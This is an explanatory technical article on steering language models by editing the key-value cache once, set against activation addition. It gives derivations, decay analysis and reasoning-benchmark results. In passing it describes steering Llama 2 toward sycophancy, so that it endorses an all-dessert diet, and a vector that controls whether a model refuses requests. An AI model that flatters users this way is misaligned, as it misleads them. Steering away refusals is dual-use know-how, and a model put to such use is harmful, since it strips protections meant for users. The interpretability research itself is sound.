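# Editing the key-value cache once to steer a language model

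## What the key-value cache is and what it means to edit it once

A transformer language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it uses information about all the earlier tokens, and much of that information is stored in the key-value cache. For each token already processed, the cache holds two kinds of vector, a key and a value, at every layer of the model. Editing the cache once means changing entries in it after the model has processed the prompt and before it starts its answer. Every later token then draws on the altered entries, so the edit can change the whole answer without any change to the model's weights or the prompt, and without further intervention while the model writes.

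Researchers make such edits to steer a model, whether to get it to reason in steps, to give one instruction priority over another, or to supply facts without putting them in the prompt. An older and better-known technique instead adds a vector to the model's internal state at every token it generates. Following a single token through the model shows how the two differ.

### One token through one layer

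Each token has a vector inside the model called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each layer reads from it and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, with no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those scores.

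A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out, attention is the only operation that makes one token's vector depend on another's. Earlier tokens can therefore affect later ones only through attention.

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Within one head, and leaving aside a normalisation step, the model multiplies the residual vector $h_t$ of the token at position $t$ by three learned matrices:

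$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V h_t.$$

These are the token's query, key and value. The head compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens before it (and with its own), turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form that is still standard:

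$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i.$$

Here $d$ is the number of components in a key, and $a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that token $t$ gives position $i$. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum is the softmax function. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the scores would grow with $d$, and large scores would push nearly all the weight onto one position.

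The head then multiplies $o_t$ by a fourth matrix, the output projection $W_O$, and the block adds the results of all its heads to the residual stream of token $t$. The feed-forward network adds its output to the same stream, and the next layer starts from the resulting vector. The keys, together with the query, therefore determine how much weight a head gives each position, while the values determine what information it takes from those positions.

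### Why a model stores keys and values

The sums above stop at $i \le t$ because of the causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, making its weight zero. In the first layer, a token's vector after attention therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. The second layer computes its keys and values from these vectors, so the same is true there and in every later layer. Adding text after a token therefore doesn't change its keys or values.

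In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) computed the cache for passages of background text separately, loaded it, and then asked questions that needed the passages. He compared the answers with those the model gave when the same text was in the prompt. Across 700 questions and two models of 8 billion parameters, the two sets of answers never differed in correctness, provided the formatting matched exactly. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports that after a change to one field in a long prompt, such as an order's status, the cache entries before the field were exactly unchanged. The entries after it were out of date, because the model had computed them while attending to the old wording.

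Past entries stay valid as the text grows, so computing them again would be wasteful. Hugging Face's *Caching*, a documentation page for the company's Transformers library, compares generation without a cache to a conversation in which one party has to start from scratch at every reply. To predict the 1,001st token without a cache, the model would repeat its work on the first 999 tokens, although only the 1,000th is new. With a cache, it looks up the earlier results. It doesn't need to keep old queries, because the calculation uses only the current token's query.

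Generation therefore has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and writes their keys and values into the cache. In decoding, it processes one new token per step, compares that token's query with all the cached keys, and appends one new key and value at each layer. After a prompt of $S$ tokens and an answer of $T$ tokens, the cache covers $S+T$ positions. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how serving systems manage the cache, puts its size for a typical 70-billion-parameter model at roughly 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens.

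Most of the open models in this line of work put one more ingredient into the keys. Attention as written above is blind to word order, since the score depends on what the vectors contain and not on where the tokens stand. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, supplies the order by rotating each query and key through angles that grow with the token's position. The rotation acts on the components in pairs and leaves the length of the vector unchanged. Write $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$. The score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is then

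$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q \cdot R_{n-m}\, k,$$

which depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where the pair stands in the text. Values get no rotation. A cached key consequently carries a stamp of its position, and a cached value does not carry one of this kind. To move a key from position 10 to position 50, software has to turn it through the angles for the 40 positions between, an operation that *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) includes among its basic cache operations. A value can move as it is.

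### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal space that stands for some behaviour. The usual recipe takes pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible, records the model's activations on each, and averages the differences. For $N$ pairs of a positive prompt $p^+$ and a negative prompt $p^-$, the vector at layer $l$ is

$$s_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-)} \big( h_l(p^+) - h_l(p^-) \big),$$

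where $h_l(p)$ is the residual stream at a chosen token of the prompt, often the last. The hope is that whatever the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction, and that the quirks of single examples wash out in the average. An early version, described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference from a single pair, for instance a prompt about love and one about hate.

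Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the version that later work usually takes as its baseline. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite, and the vector comes from the activations at that letter. To steer, they add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt:

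$$h_l^* = h_l + c\, s_l.$$

The coefficient $c$ sets how strongly the vector is applied, and a negative $c$ reverses its direction. In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal and asks for an opinion. With the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) added at a strength of 2, Llama 2 7B called this a great idea. With the same vector subtracted, the model declined to recommend the diet.

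When Panickssery and colleagues raised the steering coefficient beyond a moderate range, both human readers and GPT-4, which they used as a grader, rated the text as worse. Steering so strongly that the output turns repetitive or incoherent is usually called oversteering.

The vector and the schedule for applying it are separate choices. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same mean difference, but in its main tests it adds the vector at only one position, just before the model answers. Here, "repeated residual steering" means the schedule that Panickssery and colleagues used, which adds the vector at every generated token.

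### Editing the cache once

In a one-shot cache edit, the operator runs prefill as usual, changes some of the stored keys or values, and lets decoding proceed with no further intervention. The operator does not edit the residual stream. Editing a value changes what a past token contributes when a later token attends to it, while editing a key changes how much attention that token receives. Because the attention weights in a head sum to one, more attention to one position means less for the others. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, so an edit to a shared entry affects all of those heads.

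The simplest form adds a vector to an existing entry:

$$v_i^* = v_i + c\, s^v,$$

and likewise for the key, with a coefficient of its own. The vector comes from the same mean-difference recipe, applied to cached keys and values instead of the residual stream. Suppose a pupil puts a science question to a small model that tends to reply with a bare answer. The operator takes a vector computed from worked solutions minus bare answers and adds it to the entry for the last token of the prompt; the reply then tends to lay out its reasoning, an effect that Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) tested in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*.

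Rotation makes this kind of arithmetic riskier for keys than for values. When Pustovit added difference vectors to both, the share of coherent outputs fell to 27%, while value-only edits at the same strength left every output syntactically valid. He attributes this to adding keys that were rotated for different positions. That explanation fits the formula, but it does not rule out all key edits. Belitsky and colleagues also add vectors to the keys, but at a far lower strength than to the values, and at a token that plays the same role in the prompt as the one the vector came from.

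An edit can also scale what is already there, with no steering vector at all. A company's system prompt might tell a model to answer in English while the user's message tells it to answer in French. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, deal with such conflicts by multiplying the cached values of the system instruction by a factor above one and those of the user's instruction by a factor below one:

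$$v_i^* = m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = 1+\gamma_+ \ \text{or}\ 1-\gamma_-.$$

They do this in the heads where the user's instruction has the greater influence on the first token of the answer. The edited values then stay in place for the whole answer.

The last form replaces entries or inserts new ones. An operator who wants an assistant to keep a warm tone through a long conversation could put a reminder in the prompt, where it would take up space at every layer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, instead run the reminder through the model separately, convert it into keys and values, and make these available as extra slots at a few selected layers:

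$$K^* = [K;\, K_{\text{new}}], \qquad V^* = [V;\, V_{\text{new}}].$$

Later tokens can attend to the slots even though the conversation contains no such text. Because the new keys have no position in the conversation, Liu and colleagues store them without the rotation that encodes position. They insert the slots once, but their full method can also adjust at each step how strongly the slots compete with the rest of the context. Pustovit's preloaded passages are also insertions, as are learned prefixes, which are extra entries that come from training rather than from a text. Replacement is the same operation on positions that already exist. For example, if an order's status changes from "pending" to "shipped", an operator might overwrite the entries for that one word to avoid running the whole prompt again.

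All of these edits raise the question of why a single change keeps having an effect. Nothing reapplies it, and every new token adds an unedited entry that competes for attention, so one might expect the effect to fade after a sentence or two. Another question is whether one edit is steadier than repeated residual steering and does less harm to the rest of the output. Belitsky and colleagues argue that it should be, because steering at every token can build up across layers and tokens until the model oversteers. This is a reason to expect a difference, but knowing how large it is requires side-by-side measurements.

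Editing the cache requires access to the model's internal state. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware with the Transformers library can do it in a few lines of code, because the library stores the cached keys and values as ordinary arrays (`cache.layers[idx].keys` and `cache.layers[idx].values` in Hugging Face's sample code). A customer who only exchanges text with a company's model can't edit the cache, though the company can. The published experiments therefore use open models, from SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. There are practical limits even with an open model. Pustovit points out that a cache computed with one model will not load into a different one. Fast serving software also stores the cache in its own layout, and for one such system Liu and colleagues left the stored cache unchanged and attached their slots through a separate attention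 path.

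## Why an edit at past positions acts on later tokens

The model uses a cached entry to compute every later token, so a single edit to the entry continues to have an effect. The strength of the effect on a given token depends on that token's attention weight on the edited position. For a single head, the size of the effect follows from the attention formula.

### One head and one edited entry

Suppose an operator adds a vector $c\,s^v$ to the cached value at position $j$ and changes nothing else. The head computes its weights from queries and keys, so the weights stay as they were. For any later token $t$, the head's output becomes

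$$o_t^* = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i + a_{t,j}\, c\, s^v = o_t + a_{t,j}\, c\, s^v.$$

The shift is proportional to both $c$ and the attention weight from token $t$ to position $j$. If $c\,s^v$ has length 6 and the attention weight is 0.05, the shift has length $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$. The output projection then maps the shift into the residual stream of token $t$. If several heads share the edited value, each adds a shift proportional to its own attention weight.

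Repeated residual steering has no such gate, because it adds the same vector to every token. With cached slots, what a token receives from a slot depends on the token's query, and Liu and colleagues stress this difference in explaining why they work with them. The gate limits the edit's effect on tokens for which the edited position is irrelevant, but it also weakens the edit at any token that happens to attend elsewhere.

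A key edit works through the weights. Adding $c\,s^k$ to the key at position $j$ changes the score that token $t$ gives the position by

$$D = \frac{q_t \cdot (c\, s^k)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

which multiplies that position's term in the softmax by $e^D$. Before the edit, position $j$ had a share $a$ of the attention and all the other positions together had $1-a$. After it, the share is

$$a^* = \frac{a\,e^D}{1 - a + a\,e^D}.$$

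With $a = 0.05$, the new weight is about 0.125 for $D = 1$, 0.51 for $D = 3$, and 0.019 for $D = -1$. The sign of $D$ depends on the query, so the same key edit can increase one token's attention to position $j$ and decrease another's.

To see what this does to the output, write $\bar v$ for the weighted average of the values at the other positions. The head's output was $a v_j + (1-a)\bar v$, and the edit changes it by

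$$o_t^* - o_t = (a^* - a)(v_j - \bar v).$$

A key edit can therefore only move the output along the line between what position $j$ already holds and what the other positions supply. Its effect is limited because $a^*$ can't exceed 1. A value edit, by contrast, adds new content, and its effect has no such limit. Making both edits at once has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, because the key edit increases the weight on the added value. In the example, the added value contributes $0.125 \times 6 = 0.75$ instead of 0.3.

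By the end of prefill, the last prompt token has already produced the scores for the first word of the answer, so editing that token's cache entry would come too late to affect the word. Belitsky and colleagues want to edit that entry, so they append a neutral token, such as a newline, to the prompt. The appended token can then attend to the edited entry, which lets the edit affect the first word.

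### How the effect thins out as the text grows

Each new token adds a cache entry that takes some of the attention weight. If a head spread its attention evenly, a single edited position in a prompt of 20 tokens would get a weight of 1/20. After 300 more tokens it would get 1/320, and the shift of 0.3 from the example would have shrunk to about 0.02. Editing more positions makes the initial shift larger but doesn't slow its decline. With the same vector added at all 20 prompt positions, the shift is $c\,s^v$ times their combined attention weight, which falls from 1 to 20/320, again by a factor of 16.

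Heads need not spread their attention evenly, however, and a position with a high score loses much less. Suppose the score of position $j$ exceeds every other score by $g$, and the other $n-1$ positions are equal. Its weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}.$$

With $g = 5$, the weight falls from about 0.89 at 20 tokens to 0.32 at 320. That is a factor of less than three, compared with 16 for the evenly spread weight. In general, new tokens dilute an old position only to the extent that their own scores add to the sum. An edit lasts longest at a position that later tokens keep attending to strongly.

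This is a reason to choose the position carefully. Belitsky and colleagues found that, on most datasets, cache steering worked best when they added the vector to the same chat-format token they had extracted it from, typically the newline just before the assistant's reply. They regard such tokens as "information aggregation tokens", where the model gathers information about the request in the prompt. If that is right, later tokens would probably keep attending to that position, and the edit would be closer to the case with $g = 5$ than to the uniform one.

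Inserted slots also compete with ordinary tokens for attention. If 10 slots and 100 ordinary tokens all have equal scores, the slots together get about 9% of the attention, and with 1,000 ordinary tokens they get about 1%. Liu and colleagues instead compare the slots as a block with the conversation as a block, using the average of the exponentiated scores in each block rather than the sum. In this example, each block then gets half the attention, however long the conversation becomes. Liu and colleagues introduced the averaging so that a large block of slots would not dominate merely because of its size, but it also keeps the slots' share from shrinking simply because the conversation grows. This method changes the attention calculation at every step, so it goes beyond a one-shot cache edit.

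### Reading the edit and reading its consequences

A later token can attend to the edited entry directly, but the edit can also affect it indirectly. When a token attends to the edited entry, its residual stream changes, and so do the keys and values it adds to the cache in the layers above. Later tokens then attend to those changed keys and values. The changed residual stream can also lead the model to pick a different word, which becomes part of the text that every later token depends on.

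The second of these effects can be large. In one of Belitsky and colleagues' examples, a small Llama model answers a multiple-choice question about plants in desert soil. Without steering, its reply opens with "The correct answer is B", but with steering it opens by saying that the factors affecting plant growth need to be considered. After that opening, a step-by-step discussion is the natural continuation, even for a model with an unedited cache. The rest of the answer could therefore stay changed even after the direct effect had faded almost completely.

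To tell the routes apart, an experimenter can hold the text fixed and run it through the model again with and without the intervention. Vitenko (2026) did this in *VERS* for a related method, which steers Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, away from repeatedly checking its own work. The method adds a vector to the residual stream at paragraph breaks, about 70% of the way up the model, to make the next paragraph less likely to begin with "Wait" or a similar word. Vitenko computed the probability of every token in 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens), with and without the steering.

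About 1% of the tokens came directly after a steered break, and steering changed their probabilities greatly, with a median ratio of 793 between the two runs. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and it barely did. Their median ratio was 1.00, 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 of the 1.9 million exceeded 10. Given the same text, the model behaved almost as if the altered entries weren't there, so most of the change in the answers must have come from the different paragraph openings and what followed from them. Small changes could still matter in aggregate, since about 17,000 tokens (0.9%) had ratios outside the 0.8 to 1.2 range.

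That result doesn't settle the question for one-shot cache edits, because Vitenko's vector altered entries only in the upper layers and at a small share of positions. Cache edits usually cover all layers or the middle ones, and Pustovit found that value edits confined to the top third had almost no effect. Vitenko therefore altered entries where an edit seems to matter least. Still, his method of rerunning the same text would work equally well for a cache edit.

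### Steering the residual stream also writes to the cache

Repeated residual steering might seem to leave the cache alone, but that isn't so. Suppose an operator adds $c\,s$ to the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. The model has already computed that position's keys and values for layer $l$ and every layer below, so those entries stay the same. Layer $l+1$, though, computes its entries from the changed vector. Leaving normalisation aside, they are

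$$k_i^* = R_i W_K (h_i + c\,s) = k_i + c\,R_i W_K s, \qquad v_i^* = W_V(h_i + c\,s) = v_i + c\,W_V s.$$

At layer $l+1$, the residual edit thus changes both the key and the value at the same position, and the single vector $s$ determines both changes. Entries in the layers above also change, but in less simple ways, because feed-forward networks and further attention blocks have transformed the vector by then. A direct cache edit gives the operator more freedom, since it can use a different vector for each layer and change values without changing keys.

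The same reasoning applies to how a residual edit at one token affects the next. The later token receives information from earlier positions only through attention, so the edit can affect it only by changing cached entries in layers above $l$ or by changing which word the model outputs. An edit after the last layer changes no cached entries, so it can act only through the output word.

Under repeated residual steering, each new token therefore receives the steering vector and also attends to the altered cache entries of all earlier steered tokens. This is called cache contamination. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents it as the setting in which CAA broke down over a 20-turn conversation, with the share of fluent, on-topic replies falling from 36% to 10%. The altered entries remain after the vector is switched off, so a clean start requires recomputing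 them from the text.

The early steering method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* relied entirely on this route. It adds vectors only at some positions of the prompt, whereas other methods of the time added one at every position. It pads the shorter of two contrasting prompts to match the longer, then subtracts their activations to get one difference vector per token. It multiplies these vectors by a coefficient and adds them to the activations of the user's prompt at the input to a chosen layer, starting from the front of the prompt. The method adds no vectors to the generated tokens, so it can steer them only through the prompt's cached entries or through words the model has already written under the influence of those entries.

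The effect was still strong. Adding the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" to those of the prompt "I hate you because" led GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to continue affectionately. A vector for weddings raised the share of completions that mentioned wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer. The vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at around the sixth and then grew weaker. We would expect this decline if the cache carries the effect, because a vector added at a later layer changes the cache entries of fewer layers. The decline doesn't prove this, though, since the layers also differ in what they represent.

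The cached values seem to contribute more to steering than the cached keys. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines a vector that controls whether a model refuses requests. Holding the attention weights at their unsteered levels made little difference, but removing the vector's effect on the values eliminated much of the steering.

### Does a single edit avoid amplification?

Belitsky and colleagues claim that a one-shot cache edit avoids the build-up across layers that they see in residual steering. A change to the residual stream at one layer passes through all the layers above it, but a cached entry never goes through the network again. The operator can therefore edit every layer without one edit feeding into another.

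The argument is sound for the edited position itself. Suppose an operator edits one token's cache entries at layers 5 and 6. The model computed the layer 6 entry before the edit at layer 5, so that edit does not change it. If the operator had instead added vectors to the token's residual stream at both layers, the residual stream at layer 6 would also have contained the addition from layer 5.

A new token, though, does go through the whole network, and it reads an edited entry at every layer. Write $\Delta_t^{(l)}$ for the change that the edits cause in its residual stream after layer $l$. For one head per layer,

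$$\Delta_t^{(l)} = \Delta_t^{(l-1)} + a_{t,j}^{(l)}\, c\, W_O\, s_l^v + r_t^{(l)},$$

where $r_t^{(l)}$ covers everything layer $l$ does differently because its input has changed. The token has a different query, so its attention weights shift. The feed-forward network has a different input. The layer may also read altered entries from tokens that came between the edit and token $t$. All of this is compounding, and the edit starts it.

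Even without the last term, the shifts add up from layer to layer. If a token picks up a shift of length 0.3 at each layer of a 32-layer model, the total shift has length 9.6 when the shifts all point the same way in the residual stream, and about 1.7 when they are at right angles to one another. Standard CAA adds its vector at only one layer, so it has no additions to accumulate across layers. The advantage that Belitsky and colleagues claim on this point is over residual steering at many layers.

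The comparison across tokens is more favourable to them. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, look for ways to steer only the tokens that need it, and they hold that the displacement from steering every token accumulates over a text. Their model of the process makes it possible to see by how much. Let $x_t$ be a token's alignment with the desired behaviour, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the method steers that token and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from random noise, they assume that

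$$x_{t+1} = \phi\, x_t + (1-\phi)\beta_0 + g\, m_t.$$

Here $g$ is the push from steering one token, $\beta_0$ is the level an unsteered text settles to, and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the current alignment that carries over to the next token.

If the method steers every token, the pushes add up to $g(1 + \phi + \phi^2 + \dots) = g/(1-\phi)$. With $\phi = 0.9$, the displacement levels off at ten times a single push. If the method steers only one token, the push fades, and 12% of it is left after 20 tokens. A cache edit is made only once, but later tokens keep attending to it, so in this model its effect builds up as it does in repeated steering, but from much smaller pushes. If each token gets a push of $0.05g$, the total settles at half of one full push, and it declines if attention to the edited position declines.

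The linear model can't show that build-up is always bounded, because taking $\phi$ to be below 1 already assumes it. Eshraghi and colleagues present their stability result as applying to a linear approximation, not to the full decoding process. The approximation leaves out, for example, the case where a phrase becomes more likely each time the language model writes it.

That seems to have happened in one of Belitsky and colleagues' experiments, which used cache edits to give a model of 360 million parameters different styles of reasoning. In one style, the answer was supposed to begin with "Strategy:" and then carry out the strategy. Every reply began with that word, but half of the sampled replies repeated it in a loop. Belitsky and colleagues suggested oversteering as a possible cause, since they hadn't tuned the strength for each style. Nobody intervened after the first token, so only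 the edited entry and the growing run of repeated words could have kept the loop going. Pustovit also found that outputs lost coherence when he made a value edit strong enough.

Repeated steering doesn't always cause effects to build up. Vitenko steered at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer and found no signs of accumulating damage. Text became less repetitive over the course of the steered answers, and paragraphs stayed about the same length. The steering also kept its strength, removing at least 99% of the paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt, up to the 50th paragraph. He suggests that the effects may not have added up because breaks make up only 3–5% of the tokens. The linear model is consistent with this explanation. With $\phi = 0.9$, steering 4% of tokens produces an average displacement of less than half of one push, compared with ten pushes when every token is steered.

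Amplification therefore depends more on how often and how strongly an operator intervenes than on whether the target is the cache or the residual stream. One-shot edits should compound less than steering at every token, but they don't eliminate compounding. Some of their apparent stability may have a simpler explanation, which is that the attention gate scales down value edits. At an attention weight of 0.05, raising the coefficient of a value edit by 1 moves the head's output by a twentieth of the steering vector, while the same increase in CAA adds the whole vector to the residual stream. This difference in scale could give value edits a wide range of safe coefficients even if the two methods compounded equally.

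### Which caches correspond to a text

An unedited cache contains only what the model computed from the text. Pustovit makes this precise and calls it KV-prefix equivalence. Let $F$ be a passage and $q$ a question. Computing the cache of $F$ alone and then generating from $q$ with that cache loaded gives the same output as processing $F$ followed by $q$ in one pass.

This follows from the causal mask. Text added after $F$ can't change the entries of $F$, so generation starts from identical caches. The proof also assumes that position encodings depend only on a token's index and that decoding involves no random sampling. It fails for models whose tokens can attend to later ones. The cached positions must also be correct. When Pustovit joined two caches that each started at position 0, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 84% to 78%, and it recovered when he computed the second cache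 as a continuation of the first.

Pustovit tested this on 700 questions and, as the proof predicts, found no divergence between loading the cache and using the prompt. He describes the outputs as identical byte for byte. In eight further comparisons, where passages accumulated over several searches, one pair of scores differed by one question in 100, which he calls noise. The proof rules out any difference, so the cause is presumably in the software, such as rounding or the formatting of the prompt.

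So loading a passage's unedited cache can only make a model do what the passage in its prompt would. But Pustovit states that editing the values produces a cache that no sequence of tokens would, and a counting argument supports him. There are only countably many texts, and each produces one cache. The coefficient $c$ can take any value in a continuous range, and each value gives a different cache, so almost every coefficient must give a cache that matches no text. Computers store numbers with limited precision, but this barely weakens the argument. A vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens allows roughly $2^{340}$ different texts of 20 tokens, while a single value vector of 128 components, stored at 16 bits each, has $2^{2048}$ possible settings.

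Editing a cache also breaks links that hold in every cache computed from text. Normally, a token's key and value at a given layer come from the same residual vector, and its entries at higher layers depend on the computation at lower layers. After a value edit at layer 10, the token's key at that layer and all its entries at higher layers still reflect the old state. Multiplying some entries by a constant, or inserting slots at only a few layers, also breaks these links.

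An edit may be attractive because it can put the model into a state that no prompt could. But the model never encountered such a state in training, so it may not continue sensibly from there. Reaching more states also does not necessarily improve steering. On Pustovit's coding tasks, examples in the prompt worked about twice as well as the best value edits. Small edits presumably work because they keep the model near states that text does produce. Strong edits would move it farther away, which would explain why its output becomes incoherent.

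### Why rotation makes it hard to add keys

Some edits to keys go wrong for a more specific reason. Under RoPE, the cached key at position $j$ is $R_j \bar k_j$, where $\bar k_j$ is the key before rotation. Suppose an operator takes a steering vector from position $m$ of some other prompt. It is then a rotated vector too, $R_m \bar s$. After the addition, the score with a query at position $t$ is, apart from the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$,

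$$\bar q_t \cdot R_{j-t}\,\bar k_j \;+\; c\;\bar q_t \cdot R_{m-t}\,\bar s.$$

The original part of the key contributes to the score as if it were at position $j$, and the added part as if it were at position $m$, so the edited key has no single position.

The harm from a position mismatch varies across pairs of components because each pair turns at its own speed. In the original scheme, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position, so a mismatch of three positions rotates it by 172 degrees and nearly reverses it. An addition meant to raise the score through that pair would then lower the score. The slowest pairs turn by about a ten-thousandth of a radian per position, so the same mismatch barely rotates them.

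The mixing can start when the steering vector is made. Belitsky and colleagues' positive prompts contain worked reasoning and their negative prompts contain only answers, so the final tokens of a pair tend to be at different positions. The difference of their keys is $R_p \bar k^+ - R_n \bar k^-$, which isn't zero even if the two unrotated keys are identical. If identical keys were three positions apart, the difference in the fastest pair of components would be almost twice as long as those components, and none of it would come from reasoning. Averaging over many pairs with different gaps should cancel much of this difference in the fast components and leave more of it in the slow ones. This may partly explain why Belitsky and colleagues can add vectors to keys at low strength, while Pustovit's attempt at key arithmetic ruined most of the outputs.

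An operator who knows the positions can avoid the problem by rotating the steering vector through the missing angle before adding it. The edited key is then $R_j(\bar k_j + c\,\bar s)$, which has a single position. Liu and colleagues store the keys of their inserted slots without rotation and, at each step, compare them with a query whose rotation they have undone. By default, the slot is then at distance zero from every query, however long the conversation becomes. The slot has no place in the order of the text, so this method suits a standing reminder better than a fact whose position matters.

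Multiplying a key by a number raises none of these difficulties, because a rotation and a scaling can be done in either order:

$$\lambda\,(R_j \bar k_j) = R_j(\lambda\, \bar k_j).$$

The edited key is still a key at position $j$, and its score with any query is $\lambda$ times the old score. Scaling up a key therefore increases the attention it gets from queries with which its score was positive, and reduces the attention it gets where the score was negative. With $\lambda = 1.5$, a score of 2 becomes 3, which is the case $D = 1$ from above and raises a weight of 0.05 to 0.125. A score of $-2$ becomes $-3$, which lowers the same weight to 0.019.

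Values are not rotated by position, so an operator can add a vector from any position or multiply by any factor without mixing positions. Multiplying the value at position $j$ by $\lambda$ shifts the head's output by $a_{t,j}(\lambda - 1)v_j$. This edit uses the old value as the steering vector, giving more or less weight to what the token already contributed.

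## Experiments that add a steering vector to the cache

Belitsky and colleagues used cache steering to try to get small models to reason step by step, in a study published in July 2025 and revised that September. In 2026, Pustovit added vectors only to the cached values, to make models write more careful code and more formal answers. Both edits changed how the models wrote, often strikingly, but the evidence that they improved the answers is much weaker.

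### Turning worked examples into a cache edit

Belitsky and colleagues give GPT-4o questions from a benchmark's training set, each with its correct answer, and ask it to write out the reasoning that leads to that answer. They use these solutions to build pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same solved examples followed by the same new question, and both stop where the model would begin its reply. The examples are the training questions closest in meaning to the new one. The positive prompt includes each example's reasoning and answer, while the negative prompt includes only the answer.

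The vector comes from the model's state just before it answers the new question, after it has processed examples of how earlier questions were answered. Neither prompt contains an answer to the new question, so the vector doesn't come from text that reasons about it. In effect, the edit is an attempt to reproduce the influence of a few worked examples without putting them in the prompt.

They run each prompt through the model and record the key and value of its last token at every layer. They then average the differences between the prompts in each pair, using 100 to 400 pairs in the main experiments, to get one key vector and one value vector per layer. To steer, they run prefill on the user's prompt and then add these vectors once to a single token's cached key and value at every layer. One coefficient scales the key vectors at every layer, and another scales the value vectors.

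The method edits the last token of the original prompt, then appends a neutral token so that the edit can affect the first word of the reply. Edits at earlier positions don't need the extra token. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* gives some indirect support for editing a late position, since it found that a few tokens after the relevant field carried most of the model's decision about that field.

A grid search sets the coefficients, the number of pairs and the number of examples per prompt separately for each model and benchmark. The resulting key coefficient was 0 in at least 21 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. So although the method can edit both keys and values, its main results come almost entirely from changing values at one token.

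### Accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks

The main tests cover six instruction-tuned models: SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, Phi-4-mini with 3.8 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They use four benchmarks. ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA and PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) are multiple-choice, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. Belitsky and colleagues compare cache steering with the unsteered model and with a prompt that ends in "Let's think step by step".

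With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, cache steering raised accuracy over the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 pairings. The paper calls the improvement consistent, which is mostly true of its direction, but the average gain is only 1.3 percentage points. The step-by-step prompt did about as well, also raising accuracy in 20 of the 24 pairings, with an average gain of 1.4 points. Cache steering scored higher than the prompt in 13 pairings and lower in 11.

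They also ran each model five times with sampling, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and averaged the results. Here only 14 of the 24 pairings improved. The table shows the change in accuracy from the unsteered model, in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The number of models that improved under cache steering is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Step-by-step prompt, greedy | Cache steering, greedy | Cache steering, sampled |
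|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +1.1 | +2.6 (6 of 6) | +1.4 (5 of 6) |
| PIQA | +2.3 | +1.6 (5 of 6) | +2.0 (5 of 6) |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.5 | +1.0 (5 of 6) | −0.5 (3 of 6) |
| GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.1 (4 of 6) | −0.4 (1 of 6) |
| All four | +1.4 | +1.3 (20 of 24) | +0.6 (14 of 24) |

Belitsky and colleagues describe the sampled results as better than or on par with the baseline. That seems generous, since ten pairings got worse, although many of the changes in both directions are small enough to be noise. Only eight gains and four losses are larger than the standard deviation across runs, both with and without steering. All eight gains are on ARC-Challenge and PIQA. The largest loss is on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen2 fell from 45.7% to 42.4%.

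The comparison with the prompt probably favors cache steering a little, because the grid search tuned the edit for each pairing, while the prompt was one fixed sentence. The two methods can also be combined, and using both beat either one alone in 12 of the 24 pairings, including four of the six on GSM8K.

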